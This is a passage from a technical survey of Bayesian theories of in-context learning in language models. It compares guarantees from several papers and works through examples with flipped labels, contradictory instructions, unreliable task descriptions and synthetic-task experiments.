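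The product rule is an approximation, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose two intentions are equally likely and each of two messages fits both equally well. Each message has an ambiguity of 0.5, and so does the pair, but the rule gives 0.25. The proof multiplies the two messages' separate probabilities to get the probability of the pair, as if the messages were unrelated, but they share an intention. It also counts the prior once per message, so in the capitals example the rule would reduce the ambiguity from 0.2 to 0.0016, even though the posterior never changes.

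The rule is close to correct when priors are equal and ambiguities are small. For example, if there are two possible intentions, two messages with ambiguities of 0.1 have a joint ambiguity of about 0.012, while the rule gives 0.01. Jiao and colleagues correct the rule for the general case by replacing $\varepsilon$ with the odds $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ and adding the constant $c$ to account for unequal priors.

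The difference between ambiguity and odds matters most for a misleading demonstration. If a demonstration gives the common intention a posterior of only 0.1, its ambiguity is 0.9, and the rule multiplies the bound by 0.9. By that formula, no demonstration can do harm. But with two equally likely intentions, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds against the common intention by 9. Jiang's result is therefore reliable only when every message clearly indicates the common intention, which is close to the dominance clause. Jiang defends low ambiguity by arguing that a message people could not understand would be useless for communication. But "France: Paris" is a meaningful message that doesn't show whether the writer wants capitals or largest cities.

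Jiang's general model does not have a common intention at all. It gives each message its own, with a joint prior over the whole sequence:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_m) = \sum_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m} q(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m)\prod_{i=1}^m q(x_i\mid\theta_i).$$

A sequence of intentions has a high prior probability if the intentions go together. The intentions can differ, and Jiang uses this to describe step-by-step reasoning, where each step has a different purpose. For in-context learning, the proofs cover only sequences in which all the intentions are the same.

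That restriction produces the exponential decrease, as the synthetic language in Jiang's experiments shows. It has six intentions arranged in a ring, and after each message the writer keeps the current intention with probability 1/2 or moves to the next one. Even if a reader knows the last demonstration's intention for certain, the query has only a 50% chance of sharing it, and earlier demonstrations don't change that chance. More demonstrations can help by clarifying the last one's intention, and Jiang's trained model did get closer to its target as the prompt grew longer. Once that intention is clear, only the query itself can show whether it shares it.

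### A guarantee with finitely many demonstrations

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, gave the first guarantee for a finite number of demonstrations. They use the "probably approximately correct" framework from learning theory, which is used to work out how many examples are enough for a small error with high probability. In their model, the pretraining text is a mixture of tasks, and the user's task is one component, $\phi^*$. The demonstrations and the query are independent draws from $\phi^*$, each $T$ tokens long with the last token as the label.

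Wies and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The trained model's probabilities are within a small error of the true ones after every possible history, few-shot prompts included.
- Text before a newline is nearly independent of text after it, up to a factor $c_1$.
- Every token has a probability above $c_2$ after any text and under any task, so no prompt is impossible.
- Every task has a prior of at least $c_3$.

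Their Lemma 1 compares the probability of the demonstrations $p$ under a rival task $\phi$ and under the true one. With $k$ demonstrations, where $k$ is large enough, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{P_\phi(p)}{P_{\phi^*}(p)} < \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2}\left(\mathrm{KL}(P_{\phi^*},P_\phi) - 8\log\frac{1}{c_1c_2}\right)\right).$$

As in Xie and colleagues' proof, the log ratio is a sum with one term per demonstration. The terms all have the same negative average because the demonstrations all come from $\phi^*$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value, then replaces the limit of infinitely many demonstrations with a finite number. Theorem 1 extends the result to answers. With enough demonstrations, the predictor keeps at least half of the true task's margin between the best label and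 any other, minus a correction for imperfect independence. Theorem 2 shows that the required number of demonstrations grows only polynomially as the permitted error and failure probability shrink.

The constants make the guarantee much weaker in practice than "polynomial" suggests. "Large enough" means that $k$ exceeds $16\,T^2\log^2(1/c_2)\log(1/\delta)/\mathrm{KL}^2$. Since the divergence is at most $T\log(1/c_2)$, this threshold is at least $16\log(1/\delta)$, or 48 demonstrations for 95% confidence.

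The evidence threshold is also high. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $c_2$ is below 1/32,000, so $8\log(1/c_2)$ is more than 83, and an average demonstration would have to favour the true task by a factor of about $10^{36}$. Since one token can contribute at most $\log(1/c_2)$, demonstrations of eight tokens or fewer fall outside the guarantee. Theorem 2 states the threshold without the factor of 8, but its proof relies on Lemma 1, which requires it. These conditions are sufficient, and a real model may need far less evidence.

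Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 both state that the result still holds when the labels in the prompt are "randomly flipped". Taken literally, this means that enough demonstrations with wrong labels lead to the right answers. The proof, in the appendix, takes one step. A label is a single token with a probability between $c_2$ and 1, so replacing it changes a demonstration's probability under any task by a factor of at most $1/c_2$. The threshold is high enough that the result holds even if every demonstration's probability changes by this much. The argument does not depend on the flips being random, so it also covers a consistent reversal of all the labels.

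The lemma restricts which tasks the mixture can contain. Consider a rival task with the same inputs as the true one and the opposite labels. The two differ in only one token, so the divergence between them is below $\log(1/c_2)$, less than an eighth of the threshold. If pretraining text contains both sentiment classification and reversed sentiment classification, the lemma does not apply to either. Wies and colleagues therefore prove that labels cannot mislead a predictor whose tasks all differ strongly in their inputs. They cite experiments with random labels to support the view that demonstrations mainly identify a task, but their theorem does not cover the case where a competing label rule is among the latent tasks.

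### Choosing demonstrations by their posterior

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, turned the Bayesian account into a method for choosing demonstrations. They represent the task by a continuous variable, $\theta^d$ for task $d$, which determines the label together with the input. For some tasks, they instead let the label and the task determine the input, as when a reviewer has an opinion before writing the review. In their model, all the demonstrations are samples from task $d$. Given the task and the query, the answer does not depend on the demonstrations, so they affect the prediction only through the posterior over the task variable.

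Theorem 2.3 compares the in-context classifier with the best possible one, which knows the task. The in-context classifier can never have a lower error rate. The two rates are equal if the posterior of $\theta^d$ is exactly 1 for every query, but contrary to the theorem, this condition isn't necessary. A classifier outputs only its top answer, which is often correct well before the posterior reaches 1. In the Einstein example, one demonstration brings the posterior of "profession" to 0.952, and "a physicist" is already much more probable than "German".

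Wang and colleagues conclude that one should pick the demonstrations that maximize the posterior of the intended task. Checking every combination would take too long, so they assume that the demonstrations are independent and the prior is uniform. They then score each candidate separately by $P(\theta^d \mid x_i, y_i)$ and keep the top $k$. The dominance clause uses the same quantity, and a demonstration with a high score is likely to have the intended task as its dominant task. But Wang and colleagues use the score to choose good demonstrations, and the theorem does not require every demonstration to have a high score.

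Scoring candidates separately can miss good combinations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the intended task is naming the largest city, and the rivals are naming the capital and naming a seaport, all equally likely. "France: Paris" all but rules out seaports, and "Turkey: Istanbul" all but rules out capitals. With these invented posteriors, the Paris demonstration wins on its own:

| Demonstrations | Largest city | Capital | Seaport |
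|---|---|---|---|
| "France: Paris" | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| "Turkey: Istanbul" | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| Two like "France: Paris" | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| One of each | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The scoring rule would choose two demonstrations like the first, although one of each is far better.

To estimate the scores, Wang and colleagues added ten new tokens per task to GPT2-large and trained only those tokens' embeddings to represent the task. They then measured how strongly each labelled example predicted the task's tokens. Choosing four demonstrations this way from 100 candidates raised accuracy by 12.5% in relative terms over random choice, averaged over eight classification datasets and eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. The gain disappeared when they used random existing tokens instead of the trained ones. On 200 grade-school maths problems, demonstrations chosen with a 7-billion-parameter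 Llama 2 raised the 70-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 50.2% to 54.3%, a difference of about eight problems.

The transfer from a small model to much larger ones suggests that the scores reflect something about the demonstrations and not just one model's quirks. But all the candidates were genuine examples of the task, so the experiment shows that some correct demonstrations are more useful than others, but not how much harm a misleading one would do.

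### How fast the posterior concentrates

Theorems from 2026 give more detail about speed and confirm that evidence has to favour the true task only on average. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study regression problems of several types, such as linear and non-linear. For each prompt, they draw a type, then one function of that type, and use this function for all the examples and the query. The ideal predictor must infer both the type and the function.

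They assume that each new example, given the earlier ones, lowers the log likelihood ratio of every wrong type by at least some $D > 0$ on average. Single examples may raise it, as long as large swings are rare. With squared error, not knowing the type then costs at most

$$5B^2\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,e^{-D k/2} + (J-1)\,e^{-Ck}\right)$$

after $k$ examples. Here $B$ bounds the size of the function's values, $\alpha$ is the prior probability of the true type and $J$ is the number of types. The rate $C$ is smaller when the evidence varies more from one example to the next.

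The prior odds against the truth, $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, appear only once. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $D = 1$, they start at 99, and the exponential factor brings them below 0.01 after 19 examples. In Jiao and colleagues' bound, two tasks with priors of 0.01 and 0.99 would make $c$ equal to 99 and add a factor of 99 for every demonstration.

The assumption that $D$ stays above zero may not hold if one type contains another, as polynomials contain straight lines. A predictor based on the larger type soon predicts straight lines almost as well as one based on the smaller type. Its disadvantage per example then fades, and the exponential rate should fade too. Where the types are clearly distinct, the theory fits Wakayama and Suzuki's own experiment. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear problems, and within a few examples its error approached that of an ideal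 predictor that knew the type in advance.

When tasks vary continuously, no finite number of examples can exclude the tasks right next to the true one. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, therefore measure how different the posterior's tasks are from the true task in the data they generate. They use a Rényi divergence $D_\rho$, a relative of KL, with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If one task $\theta^*$ generates all $n$ items in the context, the expected divergence per item is at most

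$$\frac{1+\rho}{(1-\rho)\,n}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right),$$

where $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the prior density at the true task. The items may depend on one another in complicated ways, and no single item has to favour $\theta^*$.

This decrease is much slower than exponential, but the prior matters only through its logarithm. Lowering the density from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the first term, and doubling the number of items offsets that. If the density is zero, the error need not vanish, a limitation that Tong and colleagues also find in the theories of Xie, Wies and Wang.

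### What each theory asks of a single demonstration

Every theory in the table assumes that one task underlies the whole prompt. The theories differ in whether they also require each demonstration to indicate that task on its own.

| Theory | Shared generating task | Must each demonstration favour it? | Condition on the prior | Number of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Yes | No, only the average | Covers every concept | Infinite limit |
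| Jiang | Yes for in-context learning, not in the general model | In effect, since the product rule needs low ambiguities | None stated, though the proof needs one | Finite, exponential |
| Wies and colleagues | Yes | No, only the average, by a wide margin | At least $c_3$ for every task | Finite, polynomial |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No, only the whole set | Uniform, for the selection method | Finite, no rate |
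| Wakayama and Suzuki | Yes | No, only the average | Positive for every type | Finite, exponential |
| Azizian and Hasan | Yes | No | Positive at the true task | Finite, roughly $1/n$ |
| Jiao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No prior more than $c$ times another | Finite, exponential |

The dominance clause is much stronger than the shared-task clause, as an example with noisy labels shows. Suppose annotators label film reviews correctly 90% of the time. The only rival task is reversed labelling with the same error rate, and the two tasks have equal prior probability. A correctly labelled review favours the true task by 9 to 1, and a mislabelled one favours the reversal by the same ratio. The shared-task clause holds because one labelling process produced all the demonstrations.

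As the prompt grows, the inference becomes more reliable but the dominance clause becomes less likely to hold. With 10 random demonstrations, the posterior favours the true task 99.8% of the time, but all 10 individually favour it only 35% of the time. With 50 demonstrations, the posterior is almost certain to be right, while the chance that every demonstration individually favours the true task is about 0.5%.

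The dominance clause does have one advantage, since a reader could in principle check it for a particular prompt. Conditions on averages apply to demonstrations drawn at random from the task, but people often choose theirs by hand. Suppose the largest city is not the capital in one country out of five. Twenty countries picked at random would then include at least one informative case about 99% of the time. Someone who lists famous capitals might never include one, and the posterior would then stay where it started, however long the list.

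*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) uses the same two tasks, capitals and largest cities, to argue for looking at the stability of the whole prompt. If the demonstrations fit both tasks, replacing one can switch the likely answer for the USA from Washington to New York, but if they clearly favour one task, a small change to the prompt has little effect. This stability depends on the total evidence, so a prompt can be stable even when one demonstration favours the other task.

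## What theory predicts when demonstrations are inconsistent

An ideal Bayesian predictor handles inconsistent demonstrations the same way as consistent ones, by multiplying likelihood ratios. The task with the most total support gets the most weight. The predictor's behaviour is therefore easy to calculate once we specify which tasks its prior includes and how much probability each task assigns to a wrong label.

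### Adding up the evidence

Take two tasks, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_0$, and assume that the demonstrations are independent given the task. The logarithm of Bayes' rule is then

$$\log\frac{q(\theta_1\mid P)}{q(\theta_0\mid P)} = \log\frac{q(\theta_1)}{q(\theta_0)} + \log\frac{q(x\mid\theta_1)}{q(x\mid\theta_0)} + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{q(x^{(i)},y^{(i)}\mid\theta_1)}{q(x^{(i)},y^{(i)}\mid\theta_0)}.$$

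The log posterior odds are the sum of the log prior odds, the query's evidence, and a log likelihood ratio for each demonstration, which is negative if the demonstration favours $\theta_0$. The prior and the query each contribute one term, however many demonstrations there are.

In a long prompt, the average term decides the outcome. Suppose the demonstrations come independently from some process $R$, which need not match either task. It could be a careless annotator, for example, or a mixture of two tasks. The average term then approaches its expected value under $R$, which is a difference between two KL divergences:

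$$\mathbb{E}_R\!\left[\log\frac{q(x,y\mid\theta_1)}{q(x,y\mid\theta_0)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\theta_0) - \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\theta_1).$$

$\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,\theta)$ is the average log likelihood ratio of $R$ to $\theta$ over demonstrations drawn from $R$. It is zero if $\theta$ describes $R$ exactly and positive otherwise, so it measures how badly $\theta$ fits $R$. The equation holds because the probability under $R$ cancels in the subtraction.

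As the prompt grows, the posterior therefore moves toward the task that fits $R$ best, even if no task fits it well. It concentrates on the intended task if that task is closer to $R$ than every rival. The demonstrations must then favour the intended task over each rival on average, though individual demonstrations can favour a rival.

Statisticians have long known this behaviour from models that don't contain the true process. *Modular Bayesian Inference for Partially Misspecified Mixtures with Uncertain Class Labels* (2026) gives a version for data with class labels, in which the posterior concentrates on the parameter values that minimise the average KL divergence to the true distributions across classes.

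A similar result exists for in-context regression. *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an ideal predictor whose pretraining tasks form several clusters of linear functions. Lin and Lee (2024) developed this framework and also applied it to biased labels. With Gaussian noise, the log likelihood of an output falls in proportion to its squared error, so the task with the lowest error on the demonstrations fits best. Wang and colleagues prove that the demonstrations' outputs shift the predictor's weight toward the cluster whose central function has the lower average error, even if the demonstrations come from a function outside all the clusters. The inputs separately favour the cluster whose usual inputs they resemble.

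In their model, the evidence from the inputs approaches a limit as demonstrations are added, because the clusters overlap and even a very long prompt is possible under each of them. The sum above grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations only when each task fixes the distribution the demonstrations come from.

### Right, flipped and arbitrary labels

For example, a sentiment prompt might consist of film reviews whose labels follow one of two tasks. Each label matches the review's sentiment with probability 0.95 under the "normal" task and is the opposite with probability 0.95 under the "flipped" task. The reviews are equally likely under both tasks, so a correct label favors "normal" by 0.95/0.05 = 19 to 1, and a wrong label favors "flipped" by the same ratio.

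With four right and four wrong labels, the factors cancel and the odds stay at their prior value. If "normal" started out a million times more probable than "flipped", it still is, and the predictor answers as if it had seen no labels.

When the flips are consistent, by contrast, four of them favor "flipped" by $19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1, but the prior still keeps "normal" ahead by 7.7 to 1. A fifth raises those odds to about 2.5 million to 1 and puts "flipped" ahead. Even prior odds of a billion to one would only delay the switch to the eighth demonstration, because the evidence grows exponentially.

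Suppose the predictor's candidate tasks also include one in which labels are arbitrary, with probability 0.5 each. This task gives the eight labels a probability of $0.5^8$, or about 0.0039. "Normal" gives them $0.95^4 \times 0.05^4$, or about 0.0000051, so the four right and four wrong labels favour "arbitrary" over "normal" by about 767 to 1. The KL divergence from random labels is zero for "arbitrary" and 0.83 for "normal", so each demonstration favours "arbitrary" by a factor of $e^{0.83}$, or about 2.3, on average.

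The table gives the probability of the correct label on a new review. Under the prior, "normal" is a million times as likely as "flipped" and, where the predictor's hypotheses include "arbitrary", a thousand times as likely as "arbitrary".

| Demonstrations | Half wrong, no "arbitrary" task | Half wrong, with "arbitrary" | All flipped, no "arbitrary" task | All flipped, with "arbitrary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
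| 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.938 | 0.846 | 0.535 |
| 8 | 0.950 | 0.755 | 0.050 | 0.435 |
| 12 | 0.950 | 0.520 | 0.050 | 0.190 |
| 16 | 0.950 | 0.501 | 0.050 | 0.065 |

Random labels therefore have no effect on one ideal predictor and remove almost all of the other's confidence. The Bayesian account alone doesn't predict which will happen, because someone who chooses the set of tasks after seeing the results can explain either. It makes a testable prediction only if the tasks are fixed beforehand.

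The second predictor also loses confidence without losing accuracy. The "arbitrary" task favours neither label, and "normal" remains far more probable than "flipped", so the correct label stays slightly more probable than the wrong one. An experiment that scores only the top answer would miss this loss of confidence. A real model would probably start making mistakes once the two probabilities were as close as 0.501 and 0.499.

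With consistent flips, both predictors change their top answer at the fifth demonstration, but the one that includes the "arbitrary" hypothesis does so by a much smaller margin. It first gives more weight to "arbitrary", under which the labels are meaningless, and "flipped" overtakes "arbitrary" only at the eleventh demonstration.

If a fraction $f$ of the labels is wrong, each demonstration adds $(1-2f)\log 19$ on average to the log odds of "normal" over "flipped", so "normal" is favoured whenever fewer than half are wrong. But "arbitrary" becomes more probable than "normal" in the long run once more than about 22% are wrong.

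A favourable average does not protect a short prompt. If each label has a 40% chance of being wrong, a prompt with nine demonstrations has a wrong majority about 27% of the time, while one with 51 has it about 7% of the time. In Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem, the guaranteed rate at which wrong task types lose weight is proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{\nu^2 + bD/2},$$

where $D$ is the average evidence per example and $\nu$ and $b$ describe how much it varies. Halving $D$ cuts this rate to between a quarter and a half of its value, and if label noise also makes the evidence more variable, the rate falls further.

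With more than two classes, the effect of wrong labels depends on their pattern. Errors that always replace one class with the same other class support a rival rule, but errors spread evenly over ten classes support no particular rule. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) tests evenly spread errors in transformers trained on artificial classification tasks, changing each label in the prompt to a random incorrect class with probability 0.3. The networks still performed about as well as standard baselines, and their weights had much the same structure as those of networks trained without noise.

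In *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026), small transformers answered clean queries well even when 40% of the labels in the context were flipped. They also memorised the flipped labels, so a network can reproduce a misleading demonstration without applying it to the query. When the query labels were noisy too, the networks sometimes failed altogether, particularly with high-dimensional inputs.

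### When the inputs identify the task

*What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an ideal predictor can recover the original task even if the labels are replaced. The theorem starts with $t$ demonstrations from a task $z_*$, each with an $l$-token input and a one-token output, and allows any change to the outputs. It compares the model's answer with the ideal answer under $z_*$, so if the labels are consistently flipped, the correct answer in the theorem is still the unflipped one.

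The proof assumes a finite number of tasks, independent demonstrations given the task, and a positive prior for $z_*$. Every token must also have a probability of at least $c_0$ after any text and under any task. The most important condition is that the original demonstrations distinguish $z_*$ from every rival by a wide margin:

$$\min_{z\neq z_*}\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}}(z_*\,\|\,z) > 2\log\frac{1}{c_0},$$

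where $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}}$ is the divergence for a complete input-output pair.

As in Wies and colleagues' proof, the threshold allows for the worst possible label change. Such a change can raise a demonstration's log probability under a rival by at most $\log(1/c_0)$ and lower it under $z_*$ by at most the same amount, which gives the factor of 2.

Under these conditions, Proposition 6.3 bounds the expected KL divergence between the ideal answer and the model's answer by

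$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\Delta_{\text{pre}} + \exp\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{t}}{2(1+l)\log(1/c_0)}\Big(\min_{z\neq z_*}\mathrm{KL}_{\text{pair}}(z_*\,\|\,z) - 2\log\tfrac{1}{c_0}\Big)\right)\right).$$

The first term, $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$, is the pretraining error, which more demonstrations do not reduce. The second is the error from failing to identify the task. It shrinks faster the further the evidence exceeds the threshold, and more slowly when inputs are long, because the proof allows the amount of evidence from longer inputs to vary more.

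A one-token label can contribute at most $\log(1/c_0)$ to the divergence, which is half the threshold, so the inputs must contribute at least the other half. Two tasks that differ only in their labels therefore never satisfy the condition. In the film-review example with $c_0 = 0.05$, the threshold is about 6.0, but the divergence between "normal" and "flipped" is only 2.65. Like the theorem of Wies and colleagues, the proposition does not cover a model that has learned both a task and its reversal, though it does cover wrong labels on film reviews if the only alternatives are tasks with very different inputs, such as translation or arithmetic.

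The threshold is lower than the one Wies and colleagues need, but it is still high for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $c_0$ is at most 1/32,000, so a typical demonstration must favour the right task by more than a billion to one. Even if the evidence exceeds this by a factor of 22,000 (10 in natural log), with inputs 20 tokens long, the exponential term falls below 0.05 only after about 17,000 demonstrations. Some of this number is due to a loose use of Hoeffding's inequality in the proof, and a sharper one would replace $\sqrt{t}$ with a multiple of $t$.

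The pretraining term has a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues derive $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ as an average error over text like the training data. For ordinary prompts, they also assume that no prompt is much more common in use than in pretraining. The proof for wrong labels applies the same $\Delta_{\text{pre}}$ to the altered prompts without this assumption. These prompts may be very rare in pretraining text and, as with Jiao and colleagues' theorem, a low average error guarantees little about rare prompts.

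*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) treats noisy labels as this kind of departure from the training data. It argues that wrong labels contradict patterns in the training text, so a model will give them a low probability. The paper's hypothesis is that this low probability may indicate distribution shift, meaning that the prompt is unlike what the model was trained on.

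Zhang and colleagues also give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the demonstrations being consistent. It concerns log loss, the negative log of the probability that a predictor gave to the label that occurred. Over $t$ demonstrations, the ideal predictor's average log loss exceeds that of any single task $z$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1}{q(z)}.$$

When the inputs don't help to identify the task, this guarantee holds for any sequence of labels. The predictor's probability for the whole sequence is an average over tasks, so it is at least $q(z)$ times the sequence's probability under $z$. For the flipped task, with a prior of about one in a million, the excess averaged over 50 demonstrations is at most 0.28 per label. But the guarantee concerns predicting the labels in the prompt, including the wrong ones. A predictor that switches to the flipped task after five flipped demonstrations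 satisfies it, even though most of its answers are wrong by the true labels.

### Instructions that contradict the demonstrations

A prompt can also have correct outputs but misleading instructions. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, by Tong, Zeng and Zhang, who also wrote *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, distinguishes six formats. In the examples below, the intended task is addition, and every output is a correct sum.

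| Format | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One correct instruction at the start | Add: 2, 3 → 5; 6, 2 → 8 |
| 2 | One wrong instruction at the start, or none | Subtract: 2, 3 → 5; 6, 2 → 8 |
| 3 | The same correct instruction each time | 2 + 3 → 5; 6 + 2 → 8 |
| 4 | The same wrong instruction each time | 2 − 3 → 5; 6 − 2 → 8 |
| 5 | Different correct instructions | 2 + 3 → 5; sum(6, 2) → 8 |
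| 6 | Different wrong instructions | 2 − 3 → 5; product(6, 2) → 8 |

Theorem 4.3 covers formats 1 to 5. The proof writes the odds of a rival task as a product of two factors. The first depends on the prior, the instruction and the query, and is bounded above by a constant. The second depends on the demonstrations and shrinks exponentially with their number $N$, provided every pair of tasks has a positive KL divergence. The ideal predictor therefore has the same kind of exponential bound, $\beta e^{-\alpha N}$, as in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where the rate $\alpha$ is half the divergence from the closest rival. This means that enough demonstrations overcome a wrong instruction.

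The prediction depends on how one counts a repeated instruction. The proof counts it once, which makes sense if a writer chooses a symbol at the start and sticks to it. But the paper's general setup treats multiple instructions as independent draws, so every minus sign is new evidence for subtraction.

Suppose each wrong operator favors the operation it names over addition by 10 to 1, and each output favors addition over any other operation by 5 to 1. (These numbers are invented and allow for some errors in the outputs. If outputs are exact, as the paper assumes, a single correct sum can rule out subtraction.) If the repeated minus sign counts as evidence only once, addition is ahead from the second demonstration. If it counts every time, each demonstration favors subtraction by 10/5 = 2 to 1, so addition never gets ahead.

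Different wrong operators should do less harm than one wrong operator repeated, if each repetition is treated as independent evidence. Suppose three demonstrations use the operators for subtraction, multiplication and division in turn, and each operator is equally unlikely under addition and the two operations it does not name. Each rival task then gains a factor of 10 from the one operator that names it, while the outputs favor addition over that rival by $5^3 = 125$ to 1. The combined evidence therefore favors addition over each rival by 12.5 to 1, because the wrong operators divide their support among three tasks.

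The paper reaches the opposite conclusion about format 6. Theorem 4.7 gives an upper bound on the error that does not go to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, and the paper describes this as a failure to converge. But the error itself could still go to zero, because an upper bound only limits how large the error can be.

In this case the paper's own assumptions imply that the error vanishes. The theorem represents the $N$ instructions as a point in a space and considers all points within a fixed distance $R$ of the sequence in which every instruction is correct. The appendix shows that moving this far from the correct sequence multiplies a rival's odds by at most $e^{2GR\sqrt{N}}$, where $G$ limits how sensitive the instruction probabilities are. The demonstrations multiply the same odds by at most $e^{-\alpha N}$. Since $N$ grows faster than $\sqrt{N}$, the product goes to zero.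 The paper notes that the first factor grows, but not that the second shrinks faster. Its final bound does not vanish because the proof uses polynomial approximation, which introduces much larger errors.

A fixed distance also describes format 6 poorly, because if every instruction is wrong by a similar amount, the total distance grows like $\sqrt{N}$ and eventually exceeds any fixed $R$. The evidence from the instructions can then grow in proportion to $N$, like the evidence from the outputs, so the log-odds rule applies again and the source with the larger average prevails.

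The paper's experiment finds that mixed wrong operators are harder for a language model than a single wrong operator. It gave Qwen3-235B-A22B three-digit addition problems with 1 to 50 demonstrations and measured how strongly the output scores depended on the operator symbols. With "+" throughout, the dependence stayed near zero. With "×" throughout and sums as the outputs, it started high and fell as demonstrations accumulated. With a random mix of "×", "/" and "−", it rose. The paper calls the all-"×" condition "prompt 5", but by its own definitions this is format 4, because the operator is wrong and always the same.

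A model can depend on a symbol and still answer correctly, but the appendix also reports the probability the model gave to each digit of a fixed correct answer. That probability recovered with consistent "×" signs and stayed low and unstable with mixed operators. A smaller, 30-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern with larger fluctuations.

The simple calculation above does not predict this result, but a calculation over a different set of tasks might. If that set includes a task in which "×" means addition, every demonstration with "×" supports that one redefinition. With mixed operators, the model may have to learn three redefinitions, each from about a third of the demonstrations. The experiment does not test this explanation.

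### Sources that may be irrelevant

So far, the predictor has assumed that everything in the prompt concerns one task, unless "arbitrary" labels are among its options. Another approach is to include a variable for whether a piece of information is relevant at all. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, do this for written task descriptions. A description is relevant with probability $p$, which they call its reliability. Otherwise it concerns some other task and carries no information about this one. The prior over tasks given the description is

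$$p\,Q_{\text{desc}} + (1-p)\,Q_0,$$

where $Q_{\text{desc}}$ is the prior if the description is relevant and $Q_0$ is the prior without it. Statisticians use the same form in clinical trials to borrow data from earlier studies that may not apply.

The demonstrations then provide evidence about the description. If $Z = 1$ means that it is relevant, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(Z=1\mid \text{prompt})}{P(Z=0\mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid \text{description}, Z=1)}{P(\text{demonstrations}\mid \text{description}, Z=0)}.$$

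A description that the demonstrations contradict loses weight, and the predictor moves back toward the answer it would give without it.

Nguyen and colleagues measure a description's value by the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. In a linear regression problem with five unknown coefficients, a very precise description is worth about 106 demonstrations if it is certainly relevant. If there is a 10% chance that it is irrelevant, it is worth only 4.7 before any demonstrations, and making it more precise hardly helps. After 100 demonstrations, the same description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations, because by then the predictor can usually infer whether it applies.

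They also tested language models on a simpler problem, estimating the mean of a distribution from a few numbers drawn from it. The prompt included a precise description of the mean and gave a 10% chance that the description was wrong. The description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to an ideal predictor, but only 0.3 to one that never revised its 90% trust. With reasoning enabled, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal value, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two thirds of it. Without reasoning, the value for GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 was only about 1. So some current models can discount a source that the demonstrations contradict when the prompt gives the chance that it is wrong, although they seem to need explicit reasoning to do it well.

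Few real prompts state how reliable their description is, so a model has to get its estimate elsewhere. In small transformers that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the regression problem, the estimate came from training. Networks trained with 90% reliable descriptions gave the description a weight of about 0.88 when there were no demonstrations, even if every description in the test was relevant.

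In this work the demonstrations always come from the right task, but the same relevance variable can be applied to them. Suppose each label in the film-review example has a 20% chance of being irrelevant, and therefore random. A label then matches the task with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, so each one shifts the odds by a factor of about 6 instead of 19. It now takes eight consistently flipped demonstrations to overcome prior odds of a million to one, and "normal" remains more probable than "arbitrary" until about 30% of the labels are wrong, up from 22%. The "arbitrary" task is itself a relevance variable that applies to all the labels together.

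The query may also be unrelated to the demonstrations. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this in the Einstein example, in which case the query's task comes from the prior. The predictor keeps 10% of its weight on the answer it would give without demonstrations, however many professions the prompt lists. The probability of "a physicist" therefore levels off at 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.292, or about 0.66, instead of 0.70.

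## Experiments on small models trained with known tasks

The predictions so far depend on which tasks the predictor considers and the prior probability it assigns to each. For a model trained on web text, nobody knows either. Researchers therefore also train small models on artificial data, for which they choose the tasks and the prior. They can then compute the exact Bayesian answer to a prompt and compare it with the model's. When the model makes a mistake, they can tell whether an ideal predictor would have made it too.

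### Text from five hidden concepts

Xie and colleagues tested their theorem on a synthetic dataset called GINC. The hidden state in their text generator has two parts, an entity and a property. A table of ten entities and ten properties gives the token for each combination. The entity "Einstein" and the property "nationality" would give "German", for instance, although the real tokens are meaningless strings of letters. The concept sets the probability of moving from one property to another. The entity stays the same with a probability of at least 0.9 per step, so a document resembles several facts about one entity followed by several about another.

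The training text had 1,000 documents of 10,240 tokens each, and each document followed one of five equally likely concepts. Each prompt also followed one of these concepts and had up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens. All the examples in a prompt started at the same property, each with a random entity, much as every line of a nationality prompt starts with a different person's name. The correct answer was the most probable one under the prompt's concept.

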